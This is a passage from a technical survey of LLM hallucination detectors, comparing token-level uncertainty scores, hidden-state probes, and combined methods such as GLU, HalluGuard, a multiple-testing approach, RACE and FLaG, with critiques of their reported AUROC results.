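Another option is to score only the words likely to carry facts. In *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026), restricting a token score to the entity tokens in a passage, instead of averaging it over the whole output, raised its AUROC by 0.193 on HaluEval's summaries. The gain was 0.128 on summaries that mention entities absent from the source article. On another dataset, the whole-output average did worse than chance because it mostly reflected the length and style of the answers. Medina and colleagues' combined detector keeps only the most uncertain tokens.

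### Where the uncertainty falls within an error

RAGTruth's annotators marked the exact words that contradict the supplied document or have no support in it. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination if the document does not contain it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used these labels to study how uncertainty changes within a hallucination. They reproduced the logits behind each token in responses from four open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model's responses yielded between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

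One study compared the wrong tokens at each position in a passage with the correct tokens. For the first wrong token, entropy gave an AUROC close to 0.8 with all four models. For later wrong tokens, every signal tested was only slightly better than chance. This may be because the first wrong token makes the rest of the error likely. For example, once a model has written the first piece of a wrong surname, it may assign high probability to the remaining pieces.

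AUROC averages over tokens just as it averages over kinds of error. Suppose a wrong passage has seven tokens, and entropy has an AUROC of 0.8 on the first and 0.52 on each of the other six. The overall AUROC is then (0.8 + 6 × 0.52)/7, or 0.56. Entropy can therefore look nearly useless in a token-level evaluation even when it detects the start of errors fairly well. If a detector only has to flag the whole answer, one token with a clear signal may be enough.

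The 0.8 may still be an overestimate. Wrong passages probably tend to begin with names, dates and other content words, while the correct tokens include every article and preposition. The first token of a correct name would probably also have a higher entropy than "the". Snel and Oh checked for similar patterns in correct text, but they grouped correct tokens by their position in the response, not by whether they began a name. The result for first tokens also varied a lot between responses.

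### Correct names and false alarms

Yeh and colleagues' dataset allows a more direct comparison between wrong names and correct ones. It contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which an earlier project, FActScore, had split into short statements and checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o mapped the results back to the words of each biography, and the researchers corrected its labels by hand. In one biography, "American" is correct and the birth date "December 18, 1949" is wrong. Of the 18,785 labelled units, 15% are wrong. Yeh and colleagues call all of these units entities, even words such as "he" and "on".

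ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the token probabilities came from seventeen open models. The study therefore measures how improbable ChatGPT's words are under another model, which may differ from ChatGPT's own uncertainty.

An earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), gives the following results for Llama 3 8B. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong entities that the score flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Each row uses the threshold that gives the highest F1.

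| Score | How it works | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Negative log-probability of each token | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over possible next tokens | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CCP | Compares alternatives that agree with the token and ones that contradict it | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | Weights each token by how much the sentence changes without it | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
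| Focus | Scores only keywords and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

In a text with 100 entities, 15 of them wrong, likelihood would flag about 62 entities, including 11 of the errors, while Focus would flag about 26, including 10 of the errors. Yeh and colleagues conclude that scores based on individual token probabilities predict too many hallucinations, and that scores that use context do better.

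The choice of threshold explains some of this over-flagging. When 15% of entities are wrong, flagging every entity gives an F1 of 0.26, the same as CCP's. The threshold that maximises F1 for a weak score therefore tends to flag nearly every entity. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but a score with an AUROC of 0.57 would then miss most of the errors.

Some of Focus's advantage may also come from grammar. It scores every non-keyword as zero, and the dataset labels neutral function words as correct, so this filter alone should improve the ranking, even without better estimates of uncertainty. Focus still flags many correct names, such as "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale* in the actress's biography. SAR has the opposite problem with the town of Santa Cruz. It gives "Santa" and "Cruz" little weight because removing either word hardly changes the sentence's embedding.

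Likelihood also tended to indicate the most uncertainty near the start of a sentence, although hallucinations were more common near the end. The hallucination rate was 9% among the first six words and 36% among the last six. Focus missed fewer errors near the end because it carries uncertainty forward, but it also raised more false alarms there. The choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Using a larger model from the same family usually improved results by less than 0.01, although with Focus the larger Gemma 2 model improved AUROC by 0.12.

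Focus also performs fairly well against newer methods. *Enoki* (2026) verifies fact-like pieces of the text and reaches an AUROC of 0.797 on the same dataset, compared with 0.776 for prompting GPT-5.2 to find the errors. Both are close to Focus's 0.78, though the two papers may not have run the test the same way. Enoki leads Focus by more on the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms. Enoki scores 0.55 and Focus 0.40, while guessing would score about 0.15.

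### Detectors that learn where to look

A detector can learn which tokens matter instead of following a fixed rule. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels the entities in long answers and trains a probe to score every token. Such labels are expensive, but HaMI, from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025), needs only a right-or-wrong label for the whole answer.

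HaMI treats each answer as a bag of tokens. It assumes that a wrong answer contains a few bad tokens and that a correct answer contains none. A small neural network scores every token's hidden state, and HaMI keeps the $k$ highest scores, where $k$ is a tenth of the answer's length, rounded down, plus one. For one wrong and one correct answer, training minimises

$$1-\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}+\bar{s}_{\text{correct}}$$

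where each $\bar{s}$ is the mean of the $k$ highest scores. This raises the scores of the most suspicious tokens in wrong answers and lowers those in correct ones. A second term penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring tokens.

The full version also adds uncertainty to the hidden states by multiplying each one by $1+\lambda P$, where $\lambda$ is normally 1 and $P$ is the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as the answer being tested. The table gives the mean AUROC over four sets of questions.

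| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.687 | 0.676 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier on the last token | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.770 |
| HaMI without added uncertainty | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.814 |
| HaMI | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.834 |

Ablations on two datasets and two models suggest that selecting tokens contributes less than adding agreement between samples. Always using the last token instead of selected tokens lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 on average, while leaving out agreement lowered it by about 0.03. Replacing sample agreement with each token's own probability gave almost no improvement over hidden states alone.

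These experiments also provide little evidence about long answers, because answers in the ablations averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens. For a 100-token answer, $k$ would be 11, so HaMI would average the score of a single wrong token with ten others. The term that favours similar scores for neighbouring tokens might reduce this dilution, but Niu and colleagues did not test answers of that length.

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector on RAGTruth's labels for individual words. The detector uses 33 features of three types for each word. Some describe the text, such as whether the word appears in the source document. Others come from a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts the sentence. The rest use TinyLlama, a small language model, to measure how surprising the word is. A recurrent network processes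 the features in both directions, so evidence about one word can affect the scores of its neighbours.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.641 |
| All features, linear classifier on each word | 0.730 |
| All features, neural network on each word | 0.765 |
| Recurrent network, words in random order | 0.791 |
| Recurrent network, words in original order | 0.840 |

Combining the features therefore adds 0.089 to the best single feature, and replacing the linear classifier on separate words with the recurrent network adds another 0.110. The recurrent network was the same size as the neural network applied to each word, so its remaining gain over that network is unlikely to come from extra capacity. Once the network reads words in order, however, combining different types of signal adds little. In a single training run, text features alone reached 0.832 and all three types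 reached 0.845. Attention features helped more. On responses from open models, adding measurements of how another model's attention was divided raised the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.866.

Word order helps detect errors because they come in runs. A word that follows a wrong word is wrong 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct word. Itkin calculates that knowing whether one word is wrong would remove 76% of the uncertainty about whether the next one is. A detector can only estimate whether the previous word is wrong, so it should gain less than that.

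TinyLlama's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.551, which Itkin attributes to using an outside model instead of the one that wrote the text. The length of the runs of wrong words may also contribute. If 9.8% of wrong words end their run, runs average about ten words, so about one wrong word in ten is the first in its run. Applying Snel and Oh's AUROCs of about 0.8 for first tokens and 0.52 for later ones gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.52, or about 0.55, even for entropy from the model that wrote the text. The comparison is rough because one study counts words and the other counts tokens.

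Itkin's detector is also better at ranking words than at finding where an error begins and ends. Its F1 for whole passages was 0.394, while LettuceDetect, a fine-tuned text model with about 3,000 times as many parameters, reached 0.589.

In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors that score each token of a worked solution. The detectors read the question and the solution, and need neither a source document nor token probabilities. The researchers trained and tested them mostly on mathematics, so their definition of hallucination includes mistakes in reasoning. Four language models marked the errors in solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers combined these marks into training labels. Because wrong tokens are rare, the training procedure gives them extra weight.

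On wrong solutions from the MATH-500 benchmark, the 0.6-billion-parameter detector had a token-level F1 of 63.6%, up from 9.9% before this training. The 8-billion-parameter detector improved from 49.5% to 64.6%. Two much larger models that had helped label the training data, QwQ-32B and o4-mini, scored 55.1% and 71.4%. On correct solutions, the smaller detector wrongly flagged about 5% of tokens and the larger one about 1%. GPT-5 and o3 provided the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with those two models.

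The ablations vary the annotators, not the uncertainty signals. Giving all four annotators equal weight produced labels with an F1 of 60.2%, and learning the weights raised this to 78.2%. Using only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with learned weights gave 78.8%. Most of the gain in label quality therefore seems to come from giving weak annotators less weight. Even so, detectors trained on the combined labels outperformed those trained on o4-mini's labels alone.

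### When the wrong words are also probable

Suppose the wrong date in the first example is an entrenched error, and each of its tokens has a log-probability of −0.1, like every other token in the answer. The mean and maximum negative log-probability are then both 0.1, as they would be for a correct answer with the same token probabilities. No score computed only from these probabilities, even one computed from the date alone, can tell the two answers apart.

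A detector needs other evidence to catch the wrong date. HaMI may find some in the hidden states. Itkin's detector can compare the date with a source document, if there is one. Min and colleagues' detectors can detect an error from the text alone, but only if they were trained to detect that kind of error.

Min and colleagues excluded solutions with a wrong final answer from both their training data and their test set if none of the models labelling them found a mistake. The errors in those solutions are presumably the hardest for language models to recognise, and the reported F1 does not cover them.

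## Detectors that combine signals by a fixed rule

The four detectors below combine signals by multiplying them, adding them, or treating each one as a statistical test. Each detector applies the same formula to every answer, so any gain must come from which signals it uses and how the formula combines them.

### GLU: token uncertainty multiplied by hidden-state spread

GLU, short for Global-Local Uncertainty, is the combined detector that Medina and colleagues published in June 2026. It needs only one generated answer. The local part looks at the $k$ most likely next tokens at each position and computes two numbers from their logits. One is the entropy of their probabilities. The other is meant to measure how little evidence the model has for any of them:

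$$E_t=\frac{k}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}(\alpha_j+1)},\qquad \alpha_j=\ln(1+e^{z_j})$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of candidate $j$. This number keeps information that the softmax function discards. Two candidates with logits of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do two candidates with logits of 12 and 11. The entropy is 0.84 bits in both cases, but $E_t$ is 0.37 for the first pair and 0.08 for the second. GLU multiplies the entropy by $E_t$ and averages the product over the most uncertain tokens in the answer. Call this average $\bar R$.

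The global part measures how widely the hidden states spread out as the model writes. For an answer of $T$ tokens, GLU takes the $T$ hidden states at one layer and computes the dot product of every pair. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, divided by their sum, give the share $\tilde\lambda_i$ of the variation that lies along each direction. Their entropy is

$$S_2=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{T}\tilde\lambda_i^2$$

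The entropy is 0 if all the hidden states point the same way, because one share is then 1, and $\log T$ if they spread evenly over $T$ directions. GLU divides the entropy by $\log T$ and averages over the layers to give $\tilde S$, which lies between 0 and 1. (Elsewhere in the paper the divisor is $1+\log T$, which makes $\tilde S$ a little lower.) Medina and colleagues expect the hidden states to stay close to a few directions when the model retrieves a fact it knows well, and to spread over more directions when it makes one up.

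The final score is

$$\mathrm{GLU}=(1+\tilde S)\,\bar R$$

Medina and colleagues argue that the global part catches answers that are confident but wrong. However, it can at most double the token score, because the factor $1+\tilde S$ lies between 1 and 2. A wrong answer with a token score of 0.02 can reach at most 0.04, so it will always look safer than a correct answer with a token score of 0.05. The global part can reverse the order of two answers only if their token scores are within a factor of two. The example Medina and colleagues give of a recovered error has a token entropy below the median, which is a much weaker condition than near-certainty.

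GLU was tested on 18 combinations of three models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and six datasets. It had the best or joint best AUROC in 13 of them when compared only with LogTokU, which uses the logits, and RAUQ, which combines attention patterns with token probabilities. When the comparison also included the mean log-probability and P(True), GLU was best or tied in 9. The table shows averages over the three models.

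| Dataset | GLU | Mean log-probability | P(True) | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| MATH | 0.785 | 0.704 | 0.747 | 0.750 |
| GSM8K, given over several turns | 0.757 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.602 | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.563 |
| ArabicaQA | 0.589 | 0.644 | 0.634 | 0.622 |
| LongForm | 0.503 | 0.472 | 0.462 | 0.457 |
| All 18 combinations | 0.676 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.648 |

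GLU's overall lead over plain log-probability is 0.021, and most of it comes from mathematics. On TruthfulQA, where confident misconceptions should be most common, the two are practically equal. Medina and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled answers, and two of their hidden-state probes averaged 0.743 on TruthfulQA. The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about these errors that GLU does not use. On TriviaQA, GLU did slightly better than the same two probes.

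The long-form results are poor for every method. GLU scored 0.654 with the Arabic-English model Fanar, 0.496 with Qwen and 0.358 with Gemma. All five methods scored below 0.5 with Gemma, so the problem is not specific to GLU. The way the researchers marked long answers as right or wrong may partly explain the poor results.

It is also unclear how much the global part, the hidden-state factor, contributes, because Medina and colleagues never tested GLU's token score without it. In the nearest comparison, LogTokU's token score had a mean AUROC of 0.574 both alone and with the factor. Replacing LogTokU's token score with GLU's, while keeping the factor, raised the mean to 0.676, so the improvement over LogTokU seems to come from a better token score.

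They describe the gain as robust to the choice of local score, but the appendix includes four multiplicative versions with means between 0.543 and 0.574. Three of those omit the entropy of the most uncertain tokens. Omitting $E_t$ instead lowers the mean by only 0.005, so the token entropy accounts for most of the gain.

The comparison between multiplying and adding has a more serious problem. Adding $\tilde S$ to the token score gave a mean of 0.621, which Medina and colleagues take as decisive evidence for multiplication. But they write the token score with a minus sign, so it falls as uncertainty rises, while $\tilde S$ increases. Multiplication handles this correctly, whereas the two signals offset each other in the additive formula as printed.

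The results suggest that the experiment used that formula. With an unnormalised entropy, which has more influence on the sum, the additive version fell to 0.454 on average and to 0.320 for Qwen on TriviaQA. A score that low ranks answers fairly well in reverse. A fair test of addition would flip one sign, and the corrected sum might do considerably better than 0.621. The corrected sum would also avoid the factor-of-two limit, because a large enough spread could outweigh any token score.

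### HalluGuard: a data part and a reasoning part

GLU's two parts correspond to places where a signal appears, whereas *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from two causes of error. Data-driven hallucinations come from missing or flawed knowledge, and reasoning-driven hallucinations come from mistakes made while working through a problem. The paper classified 98% of wrong answers on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 as reasoning errors, compared with 89% on a set of instruction-following tasks.

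Their theory represents each answer as a vector. Let $u^*$ be the vector of the correct answer, $u_h$ the vector of the answer the model gave, and $\mathbb{E}[u_h]$ the average over all the answers it might have given. The triangle inequality splits the error in two:

$$\|u^*-u_h\|\le\|u^*-\mathbb{E}[u_h]\|+\|u_h-\mathbb{E}[u_h]\|$$

The first part is called the "data-driven" term and the second the "reasoning-driven" term, but "bias-variance decomposition", the name used in an appendix, is more accurate. The two parts separate consistent errors from varying ones better than they separate missing knowledge from faulty reasoning. If a model makes the same reasoning mistake every time, its average answer is wrong and the error falls in the first part. If it lacks a fact and guesses differently each time, much of the error falls in the second.

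Zeng and colleagues then bound each part, which gives what they call the Hallucination Risk Bound:

$$\|u^*-u_h\|\le\left(1+k_{\mathrm{pt}}\log\mathcal{O}(P,L)+k\,\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{mismatch}}}{\mathrm{Signal}_k}\right)\inf_{u\in U_h}\|u^*-u\|+|\mathcal{L}|\,e^{-K\epsilon^2/C}\,\alpha\,(e^{\beta T}-1)$$

The first part depends on the distance between the correct answer and the closest one the model can represent. This distance has more weight when the training data differ from the task ($\epsilon_{\mathrm{mismatch}}$) or when the model represents the task weakly ($\mathrm{Signal}_k$). $P$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the prompt length. In the second part, $K$ is the number of sampled answers, $|\mathcal{L}|$ is the number of sampled reasoning paths, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $\beta$ is the upper limit on how fast small disturbances grow at each step. The remaining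 symbols are constants or error tolerances.

The bound rests on three stated assumptions:

- The answer vectors have a finite number of dimensions and finite variance.
- Changing a few tokens moves an answer's vector by a limited amount.
- A small disturbance to the model's internal state changes its average answer smoothly.

Zeng and colleagues also assume that the combined effect of disturbances over $T$ steps is at most $e^{\beta T}$.

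The second part of the bound is hard to accept as stated. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and their vectors are 1 and −1. The average is 0, so every answer is 1 away from it, no matter how many are sampled. But with the other constants fixed, the bound on this distance shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. The exponential factor comes from inequalities that limit the probability of a large deviation, but here it multiplies the size of the deviation. The bound is better read as a rough argument for measuring two things than as a guarantee.

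The quantities in it are also impractical to compute, so HalluGuard uses a substitute:

$$\mathrm{HalluGuard}=\det(\mathcal{K})+\log\sigma_{\max}-\log\kappa^2$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ is a matrix based on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs would affect a network's parameters during training. Its determinant, the product of its eigenvalues, represents the data part. For the reasoning part, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that one generation step can amplify a disturbance, and $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

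The signs of the three terms do not follow from the theory. Larger values of both $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ should indicate greater instability, but one raises the score and the other lowers it. The determinant's sign is unclear too, because the error bound falls as the determinant rises in the main text but rises with it in the appendix. Zeng and colleagues recommend rescaling the three terms on a validation set before adding them, since otherwise the term with the largest range would dominate.

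HalluGuard samples ten answers and takes the middle-layer hidden state of each answer's last token. It clips extreme values and computes the score from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. The method closely resembles EigenScore, which also measures how the hidden states of several samples spread out. Small added layers adjust the hidden states so that different models are comparable. Zeng and colleagues trained these layers without hallucination labels but used a validation set to choose the training settings.

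HalluGuard beat 11 other methods in most tests across ten benchmarks and nine models. Its best AUROC was 0.846 on RAGTruth, 0.818 on MATH-500 and 0.771 on TruthfulQA, with leads of up to 0.08 over the second-best method. The results table labels the MATH-500 rows as BBH, a different reasoning benchmark, so it is unclear which benchmark those results come from.

The labelling method affected AUROC more than the choice between the top detectors did. With the model QwQ-32B on RAGTruth, HalluGuard's AUROC was 0.846 when the researchers labelled answers by word overlap with a reference, but 0.718 when a language model labelled them. EigenScore's AUROC fell from 0.777 to 0.661, so HalluGuard still scored higher.

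A more practical test used each score to choose between partial solutions while the model was still writing. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.0% with HalluGuard and to 78.0% with the next-best score. HalluGuard's score therefore seems useful whether or not the theory behind it is correct.

There is also some evidence that the two parts do different jobs. Zeng and colleagues report these correlations, apparently with detection performance, for three datasets:

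| Dataset | Data part, $\det(\mathcal{K})$ | Reasoning part, $\log\sigma_{\max}-\log\kappa^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| MATH-500 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.67 |

SQuAD's questions are about a supplied passage, so the pattern fits the intended roles. But the pattern is a difference between types of task, and both kinds of error can occur within one task. In slides about the work, Zeng and colleagues write that a detector should identify the mechanism of failure. HalluGuard's total does not, though a user could inspect its two parts separately.

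Zeng and colleagues also report that data-driven errors dominate in chains shorter than about 15 steps and reasoning-driven errors in longer ones. This finding is weaker than it sounds because, in the bound, the reasoning part grows exponentially with $T$ while the data part does not depend on $T$, so the reasoning part must eventually dominate for any positive $\beta$. They checked the bound in a synthetic study where the "empirical" risk was the two theoretical components plus a little random noise, so the close match between the curves is little evidence about real models.

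One of their case studies shows how hard the causes are to separate. John saves $3 a day for four weeks and buys a $12 toy, so he should have $72 left. The model turns "four weeks" into "40 days", multiplies 3 by 40 and ends with $108. Zeng and colleagues attribute a slight rise in the data-driven signal to the initial slip, and the later growth in risk to reasoning. But misreading four weeks as 40 days is not a gap in knowledge, and the rest of the solution follows correctly from that one mistake.

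### Multiple testing: a limit on false alarms

Neither GLU nor HalluGuard comes with a threshold. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* combines scores using a method that provides one and limits the rate of false alarms. It makes each test stricter so that false alarms don't build up across the scores.

It first needs a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly. For each score, it compares the new prompt's value $t$ with the values $s_i$ from the $n$ calibration prompts and computes a conformal p-value:

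$$q=\frac{1+|\{i:s_i\ge t\}|}{1+n}$$

The p-value is roughly the share of correctly answered calibration prompts that look at least as suspicious as the new one. If 4 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new prompt, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Converting scores to p-values puts them on the same scale, so nobody has to decide how many units of semantic entropy equal one unit of lexical similarity.

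With $K$ scores, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the prompt if, for any position $j$,

$$q_{(j)}\le\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K}1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. This is a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to handle many tests at once, adapted for scores that may depend on each other.

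With four scores, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the thresholds are 0.008, 0.016, 0.024 and 0.032. If the p-values are 0.012, 0.014, 0.20 and 0.50, the smallest is above its threshold but the second smallest is below its own, so the method flags the prompt. Two moderately suspicious scores can therefore flag a prompt together when neither would alone. However, the method is less sensitive when only one score is informative. A score with a p-value of 0.05 would flag the prompt in a single test at the 10% level, but the combined rule would not flag it if the other three scores looked normal.

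If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of that set. The required size depends only on $\alpha$, $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $K$, so it is the same for every model and dataset. With the settings above and $\delta=0.10$, the required size is roughly 4,000 prompts.

The guarantee does not cover how many hallucinations the method catches, so a detector that never flagged anything would satisfy it. It also holds only if new correct prompts resemble those in the calibration set. A hospital that calibrated on trivia questions could not count on the 10% limit for questions about drug doses.

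The definition of "correct" also matters. The researchers sampled 20 answers per prompt and compared each with a reference using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. They labelled a prompt as free of hallucinations if at least 18 of the 20 answers scored 0.3 or more. The 0.3 threshold is lenient. "1 October 1997" scores 0.67 against "1 October 1998" because two of the three words match, so a prompt would enter the calibration set as free of hallucinations even if the model gave that wrong year all 20 times.

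The 18-out-of-20 rule causes a different problem. Calibration answers that all resemble the same reference will usually resemble one another, so any method that measures disagreement gives the calibration prompts low scores. A prompt that the model answers correctly 15 times out of 20 counts as one that produces hallucinations, so flagging it counts as a success even when the user received one of the 15 correct answers.

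The tests covered four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-V2.5) on CoQA and TriviaQA. The researchers report that the combined method performed consistently well across them, as measured by AUROC and the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. The performance of individual scores varied much more. Such consistency is useful when nobody knows in advance which score will suit a new model.

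The choice of scores limits how useful this reliability is. The scores described in the paper are two versions of semantic entropy, lexical similarity, and a measure that treats the similarities between samples as a network. All four look for differences between answers to the same prompt, so they all tend to miss entrenched errors. The statistical method could also combine a consistency score with a judge or a hidden-state signal, which would better test whether combining evidence catches such errors.

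### RACE: agreement in the reasoning as well as the answer

When a model's sampled answers agree, differences in the reasoning behind them can still reveal an error. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents RACE, which applies this idea to reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

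One of their examples is the question "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered New York in three of four outputs. One output reached that answer through the firm Smith Barney, another through a company called "Smith & Nance" and a third through the advertising agency Ogilvy. The answer is labeled a hallucination, but a detector given only the final answers would find them fairly consistent.

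RACE generates one main output and several random samples. A small language model first condenses each chain of thought to the steps that lead to the answer. Wang and colleagues trained this extractor on summaries by a stronger model such as GPT-4o, and kept only summaries that led to the right answer and that the original reasoning supported. RACE then adds four scores with equal weight:

$$S_{\mathrm{RACE}}=S_{CC}+S_{AA}+S_{CA}+S_{\mathrm{Coh}}$$

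- **Reasoning consistency** ($S_{CC}$) is the average probability that a step in the main reasoning contradicts the sampled reasoning. Steps that matter more to the answer, as measured by the extractor's attention, get more weight.
- **Answer uncertainty** ($S_{AA}$) is a version of semantic entropy called SINdex, which reduces a group's share if the answers in it are not very similar.
- **Reasoning-answer alignment** ($S_{CA}$) measures how uncertain the extractor is about the sampled answers after reading the main reasoning.
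- **Internal coherence** ($S_{\mathrm{Coh}}$) is the share of names and other entities in the full chain of thought that are missing from the condensed version. RACE uses it only for reasoning models.

The second score adjusts for similarity, so it can be above zero even when all the answers fall into one group. If their average similarity is 0.8, for example, the score is −0.8 ln 0.8, or 0.18. The fourth score is more questionable. If a chain of thought mentions ten entities and the condensed version keeps four, the score is 0.6. The model may have been speculating, or it may have considered several candidates and correctly ruled them out.

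Wang and colleagues base the formula on the joint entropy of the reasoning $R$ and answer $A$, given the question $Q$:

$$H(R,A\mid Q)=H(R\mid Q)+H(A\mid Q)-I(R,A\mid Q)$$

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning tells us about the answer. They use $S_{CA}$ in place of $-I(R,A\mid Q)$. But $S_{CA}$ is closer to $H(A\mid Q,R)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the reasoning is known, and the two are related by

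$$-I(R,A\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q,R)-H(A\mid Q)$$

Substituting this into the first equation cancels $H(A\mid Q)$ and leaves $H(R\mid Q)+H(A\mid Q,R)$. By that logic, RACE should add only $S_{CC}$ and $S_{CA}$, and including $S_{AA}$ counts the uncertainty about the answer twice. The double counting may be harmless or even helpful, but the equation doesn't justify equal weights. The four scores also have different ranges, so equal weights don't give them equal influence.

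Wang and colleagues tested RACE on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and HotpotQA, with both reasoning and ordinary models. They report that RACE performed best overall and that their ablations support the view that each module adds something the others don't.

Zeng and colleagues, a rival group, tested RACE as a baseline. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, RACE had an AUROC of 0.711 on RAGTruth, compared with 0.665 for semantic entropy. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, the scores were 0.864 and 0.804. With two models that do not write long chains of thought, RACE had no such advantage on RAGTruth. It scored about the same as semantic entropy with Mistral-7B (0.663 against 0.660) and lower with OPT-6.7B (0.643 against 0.702). This fits the idea that the reasoning contains extra evidence. EigenScore scored higher than RACE on RAGTruth with all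 three models.

RACE can still miss a misconception if the model justifies it the same way every time. The reasoning and answers would then be consistent across responses, and the reasoning would support the answer. Only the coherence score might flag the error, and only if the model's reasoning had included other possibilities.

### Labels, samples and access

These designs need different things from the user, and that may decide the choice before accuracy does.

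| Detector | Labelled data | Answers to generate | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLU | None | One | Logits and hidden states at every layer |
| HalluGuard | No hallucination labels, but a validation set for scaling and settings | Ten | Hidden states |
| Multiple testing | Reference answers for the calibration prompts | Twenty in the experiments | Text, plus token probabilities for some scores |
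| RACE | None for detection, but question-answer pairs to train the extractor | One main answer and several samples | Text, including the chain of thought |

GLU and HalluGuard are practical mainly for models whose weights are available. The other two can work through an ordinary interface, although RACE is much less useful if the provider hides the chain of thought. Sampling takes more compute for reasoning models because each additional answer includes its own long chain of thought.

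Medina and colleagues found that the best balance of signals varied by task, and they suggest adaptive weighting as a next step. On ArabicaQA, LogTokU was close to chance and RAUQ was clearly better with all three models, but GLU still multiplied everything by its token score and did worse than RAUQ with two of the models. HalluGuard's correlations also suggest that the best balance depends on the task, because a part of the score that is informative about mathematics can be much less informative about reading comprehension.

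## FLaG: a trained detector that sorts answers into groups

FLaG (Fine-Grained Latent Grouping) learns a rule from labelled answers and lets the weight of each signal vary from one answer to the next, whereas GLU, HalluGuard, the multiple-testing method and RACE each apply one fixed rule to every answer. Ye and colleagues presented it in 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. FLaG is a small network that takes a language model's hidden states and token probabilities as input and leaves the model unchanged. It needs only one generated answer, but it doesn't work with a model that returns only text.

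### From an answer to one vector

Once the model has written an answer, FLaG runs the question and answer through it again and collects three vectors:

- the hidden state of the last token
- the average hidden state over the answer's tokens
- that average minus the average over the question's tokens

The third vector is meant to measure how far the answer has drifted from the question. It is probably coarse, since replacing the right surname with a wrong one might hardly change it. Ye and colleagues do not specify which layer the hidden states come from, and that choice can matter. The detector in *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024), which learns from unlabelled answers, worked best on Llama 2 with hidden states from about the 8th to the 14th layer, and did worse with later layers.

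FLaG also computes seven numbers from the token probabilities:

- the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the tokens' log-probabilities
- the average entropy over possible next tokens
- the average gap between the two highest logits
- the share of tokens with a log-probability below a fixed threshold
- the number of tokens in the answer

The minimum and standard deviation help with long answers, where one bad token barely changes the mean. In the earlier example, a 100-token answer with one wrong date had a higher mean log-probability than a correct answer. But the answer with the wrong date has a minimum of −4 and a standard deviation of 0.39. If every token in the correct answer has a log-probability of −0.15, its minimum is −0.15 and its standard deviation is zero. A classifier given all three numbers can learn to rely less on the mean.

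A linear layer $f_{\text{proj}}$ transforms the three vectors, which are joined end to end as $\psi$. FLaG then appends the seven numbers, $\phi$, and passes everything through a two-layer neural network with 1,024 hidden units:

$$r=f_{\text{MLP}}\big([\,f_{\text{proj}}(\psi);\ \phi\,]\big)$$

The result, $r$, is the answer's evidence vector, with 4,096 dimensions for Llama-3-8B. FLaG therefore combines two of the four kinds of evidence described earlier, token probabilities and hidden states. It does not use agreement between samples or a model's judgement of the answer.

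### Groups, weights and scores

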